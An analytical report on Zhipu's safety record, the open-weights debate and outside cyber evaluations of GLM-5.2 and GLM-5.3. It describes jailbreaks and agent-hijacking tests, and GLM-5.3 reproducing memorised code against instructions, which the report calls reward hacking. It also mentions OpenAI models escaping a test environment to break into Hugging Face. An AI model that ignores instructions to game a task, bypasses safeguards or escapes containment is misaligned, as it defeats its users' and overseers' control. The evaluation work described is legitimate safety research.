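KEG's best-known work on alignment deals mainly with whether a model is useful. AlignBench, which Tang and colleagues released in 2023, tests how well models respond to requests in Chinese. It has 683 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics, role play and professional knowledge. Many are based on questions people had asked the group's own chatbot.

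Each question comes with a reference answer that people have checked. The tested model writes its own answer, and a second model, originally GPT-4, acts as judge and compares the two. The judge rates the answer on several criteria, which depend on the category. A mathematics answer needs to be correct, for example, while a story also needs to be creative. The judge then explains its ratings and gives a final score from 1 to 10. The researchers compared these scores with those of human raters to see whether the judge could replace them. Using a model is far cheaper than employing people, though it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

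None of the eight categories covers harmful requests. "Alignment" here means doing what the user wants, so a high score is little evidence of whether a model would refuse to help with a cyberattack.

SafetyBench, also from 2023, is closer to safety in the usual sense. It has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, on subjects such as illegal activities, mental health and privacy. Tang is a co-author, but the project came from another Tsinghua group, Conversational AI, led by Huang Minlie. Huang also co-authored AlignBench, so the two groups clearly work together, but much of Tsinghua's research directly on safety was done by Huang's group and others and shouldn't be credited to KEG or Zhipu.

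Zhipu's developers have used SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, on their own models, including GLM-4. The 2024 ChatGLM paper also describes removing risky material from the training data and employing testers to provoke harmful answers, which people then corrected for use in training. These are ordinary precautions. SafetyBench measures whether a model can recognise the safe option, but not what the model will do when someone tries to misuse it or when it works alone on a long task.

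This record is thin for a group that has published so much on building models. It includes little on the dangers that Tang's fourth priority would have to address, such as models that pursue their own goals or help people make weapons.

### The argument over open weights

Tang thinks restricting access to advanced AI is the wrong way to make it safe. In an internal memo that Bloomberg reviewed, probably the July letter, he wrote that frontier AI should remain open to many people instead of a select few. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, he argued that safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers.

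The usual argument for this view is that many independent people will find flaws faster than one company's staff. Open weights do allow some kinds of checking. Researchers can study a model's internal computation, as mechanistic interpretability requires, and test the model without the company's permission. They can also keep using the same version after the company replaces it.

But open weights differ from ordinary open-source software in two ways. Software engineers can usually find the faulty line of code and correct it, whereas the cause of a model's bad behaviour lies somewhere in billions of numbers. And a developer who finds a remedy can't apply it to the copies that other people hold. A new version helps only those who want a safer model, because people who want a dangerous one will keep the old version.

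Opponents of open release add that anyone with the weights and a modest budget can remove the safeguards. Publishing a model therefore gives its abilities to everyone, including people who want to build biological weapons or attack computer networks.

Supporters reply that attackers will get capable models anyway, so restrictions mainly hurt defenders. A hundred cybersecurity experts made this argument in an open letter when the US government restricted an advanced American model in 2026. The argument is persuasive when similar models are already easy to obtain, but much weaker for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because releasing that model gives attackers access they didn't have. Whether a release helps defenders more than attackers also depends on the danger. Defenders can use a model to find and fix software faults, but there is no comparably quick fix for a new pathogen.

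This makes it important to know what a model can do before its weights are released, which is why the thresholds that Zhipu promised in Seoul matter. Tang also has a commercial interest in openness, since free weights have helped Zhipu's models spread around the world. Zhipu has nevertheless become more cautious than his argument might suggest, and has delayed the release of its latest weights.

### Beijing's proposed limits

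Shortly before Tang's memo became public, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models. The Chinese government has often supported open-source AI, but China's rivals can download open models too.

The commerce ministry then published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreign use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. New open-source exports that fall under the controls would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

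If the rules take effect in this form, people abroad could keep using the GLM weights that Zhipu has already published, and its sales of online access would continue. Future weights might need a licence, depending on whether the model counts as restricted. So might the "sovereign AI" systems that Zhipu wants to install for foreign governments. The government could then delay or block a release that Zhipu considered safe. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) noted that exporters of the listed technologies already have to register in advance while they wait for the final list.

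## The release of GLM-5.3 and what outside tests found

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. Two government bodies soon tested it: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their results are a useful baseline for GLM-5.3, which has the same base model but is much better at attacking software.

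### The tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall ability, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, in cyber ability. CAISI compares models by combining many test results into one scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time.

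GLM-5.2's results varied widely between tests, which the combined figure doesn't show. On graduate-level science questions it scored 91.4%, about the same as the newer Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%). On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't have trained on its answers, which may explain part of the difference between Zhipu's ranking and CAISI's result.

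The main cybersecurity test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to write an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. The score depends on how much control the exploit gains. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking.

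GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which could run for up to 300 steps. Its safeguards seem to respond much more to a stated bad purpose than to the nature of the work. However, writing exploits is a normal part of security research, so refusing would sometimes be wrong. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

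GLM-5.2 did better on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI's software also developed attacks tailored to each model. These took longer to work on GLM-5.2 than on the other open-weight models, but US closed models resisted them for longer still. Zhipu had published no results of its own on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards.

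UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This gap is how long defenders have before the closed models' abilities become available to everyone. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It was almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a small set of such networks. The networks also have no active defenders.

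### The announcement and the two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the company's description of this ability as "emergent" is only partly right. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws and was surprised by how much better it became at exploiting them.

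The company planned to release the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on the safeguards. Selected partners would get the model first, and a "trusted access" programme would limit the model's most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

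Zhipu said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to the released weights. Anyone with a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, and nobody verifies the users of a downloaded model. Zhipu acknowledged in its announcement on X that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release. The delay could give defenders a short head start and Zhipu time for testing, but it couldn't make the restrictions last.

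On the same day, Zhipu opened a public site listing vulnerabilities that its models had found. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) counts 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. It describes 1,097 as medium to high severity, whereas Axios described more than 1,000 as "critical and high". The first description is probably safer, because ChinaTechNews's *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) also uses "medium-to-high". Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms contributed, so the list doesn't show what the model can do alone.

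Zhipu also started an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model for defensive work. Another service, OpenVuln, uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article that ChinaTechNews reposted.

The weights appeared at the end of August, about two weeks after the announcement, under Zhipu's own licence.

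### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Zhipu compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the restricted version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on three cyber tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws in V8) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
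| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

It is a little unclear which model the figures in the last column belong to. Reuters reported them as Mythos 5's, but the model card lists them under Fable 5, the public version with safeguards.

To confirm a flaw, a model has to show that a program mishandles some input, for instance by crashing. To exploit it, the model has to use that mistake to take control of the program, usually in several stages and despite protections meant to stop it. Most crashes never become useful attacks. A defender can often repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, but a working exploit helps show which repairs are urgent. Zhipu's scores put GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5 at confirming flaws and well behind it at exploiting them. However, GLM-5.3 improved most at exploitation, scoring more than twice as high as its predecessor.

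A high CyberGym score also doesn't mean that a model will find new flaws at the same rate, because the test uses known ones. Noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis from an Italian technology site, cites the CyberGym paper's finding that 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed new vulnerabilities after people checked them. Zhipu's list of vulnerabilities is better evidence of practical use, though the company compiled it and had expert help.

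### Four outside tests of GLM-5.3

CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading US systems. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave the model three attempts at each flaw and counted the best, and the model averaged about 9.8 points out of 16. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag, based on an index by the research group Epoch AI. Results from different tests can easily differ by two or three months, so neither figure should carry much weight on its own. Both sources ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at the time.

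Anthropic's results followed on 29 September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The Mythos model was probably Mythos Preview, the version from April, which would again make the gap about four months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

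Anthropic competes with Zhipu. It sells access to closed models and had defended restricting Mythos, so it benefits if customers and governments see GLM-5.3 as a reckless release. That is a good reason to be careful with its comparison of safeguards, for which it chose the tests and its own models did best. Its finding about GLM-5.3's ability is easier to accept because organizations with no competing product reached similar conclusions.

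One of these was the AI Safety Institute in Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, which published its results on 30 October. It also used the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, generally with one attempt each. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16 in the first run, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The testers found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the tasks. They changed three settings, mostly to do with how the test software handled the model's earlier reasoning, and ran both models again.

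This time GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8, included for comparison, averaged 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the highest of five levels of control in eight tasks, Opus 4.8 in one and GLM-5.2 in none. The whole set cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per task. If the institute had stopped after the first run, it would have reported that the new model was nearly harmless. Any test that finds a model weak could be wrong in the same way, including one a developer runs before releasing the weights.

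The institute cautioned that it had tested V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser. It also noted that the flaws were already public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen material about them in training, and that the results don't show that the model can find unknown flaws.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the two sets of scenarios weren't identical.

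### Ignored instructions

Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 found flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had made some use of the original code, which it remembered from training. No rule forbade this, and Irregular had seen closed models do it too. But it means that a test of finding flaws can partly be a test of memory, even without internet access.

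In separate tests, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. It repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word anyway, and used it to reach the right answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score while breaking the rules of the task.

The attack scenarios showed a risk of misuse, while the memory tests showed misalignment. In the attack scenarios, GLM-5.3 did what it was told, and the danger comes from people who would tell it to do harm. In the memory tests, it didn't follow a harmless instruction. Training the model to refuse malicious requests would not fix this second problem, because the request wasn't malicious. Restricting access to trustworthy users would not fix it either, because the model would still ignore their instructions. A company that uses GLM-5.3 to repair its own software could have the same problem if, for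 example, it told the agent to leave certain files alone.

The finding doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has hidden goals. Some of the violations may have been failures of ability, if the model is bad at telling what it remembers from what it has worked out. Reinforcement learning is a plausible contributor, since it can reward a correct answer however the model reached it. Zhipu had studied reward hacking during GLM-5.3's training and tried to prevent it, but apparently didn't fully succeed. Irregular advises organisations to test whether a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its answers.

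### Attackers and defenders

The best example of an open GLM model helping a defender predates GLM-5.3. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate, after safeguards had prevented leading US models from helping. A vetted-access programme might have solved this in principle, but having to apply for access is little help during a breach.

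Zhipu makes a broader version of this argument. When it announced GLM-5.3, it wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and needs an open shield too. It thinks small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have the tools that Anthropic gives to selected organisations. Cost matters to these groups, and a long simulated attack cost UK AISI an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Defenders can run an open model without sending confidential code to another company. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

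Attackers get the same savings, and the privacy is worth more to them. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would gain from an agent that helps with many ordinary tasks while they supervise several attacks at once, because most cybercrime isn't held back by any single difficult task. If they run the model on their own machines, no provider can see what they are doing or close their accounts. If Saxe is right, GLM-5.3 could be useful to criminals without matching Mythos 5.

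An experiment by Epoch AI suggests that finding flaws faster isn't enough for defenders. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack browsers after developers publish a fix but before users receive it. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions they tried, at about $1,000 each once the setup was ready. It failed against Chrome, on which they spent around $100,000. No provider, including Zhipu, refused their requests. They also reported a previously unknown Firefox flaw to its developer, Mozilla, which fixed it in October. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall, but their results mean that a fix can help attackers until it reaches users.

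Some commentators thought the alarm was exaggerated. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* pointed out that Kimi K3, a leading open model from Moonshot, had failed to reach the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks in a joint July test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026). That argument was reasonable then, but it no longer holds, because GLM-5.3 reached that outcome seven times in the Japanese test.

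Another view is that the argument over release no longer matters much. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on stronger defences. Better defences are needed either way, but delaying an open release by a few months would let defenders repair more of the flaws already found with closed models. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find over 10,000 vulnerabilities before a comparable open model arrived.

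The release of GLM-5.3 probably gave attackers more new capabilities than it gave defenders. Large organisations could already use strong closed models for defence, some of them through vetted programmes, while criminals had no comparable model that they could run in private and strip of its safeguards. The main exceptions are small security teams and open-source projects, which gain a great deal. This judgement is based on who had access to such models. The tests measured what the model can do in simulations and experiments, and provide little evidence of how many real attacks it has caused or prevented. Attackers with private copies also leave less evidence than defenders who publish their successes.

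Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings, and it does not appear to have answered Anthropic's in detail. It has come closest to addressing the main objection by acknowledging that it can't control released weights.

### GLM's rank in December 2026

GLM-5.3 no longer ranks at the top of the open-weight models. In August it tied with Kimi K3 at 60 points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, where Claude Opus 5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 63. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* concluded that the gap seemed to be shrinking, but that GLM-5.3's progress was in a narrower set of abilities and didn't show that Zhipu had overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI more broadly.

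Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in early November. It led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Ament and colleagues had already noted that early scores suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of attack they tested. Zhipu has not released the weights of its newer model, GLM-5.4, so that model can't yet compete for the open-weight lead.
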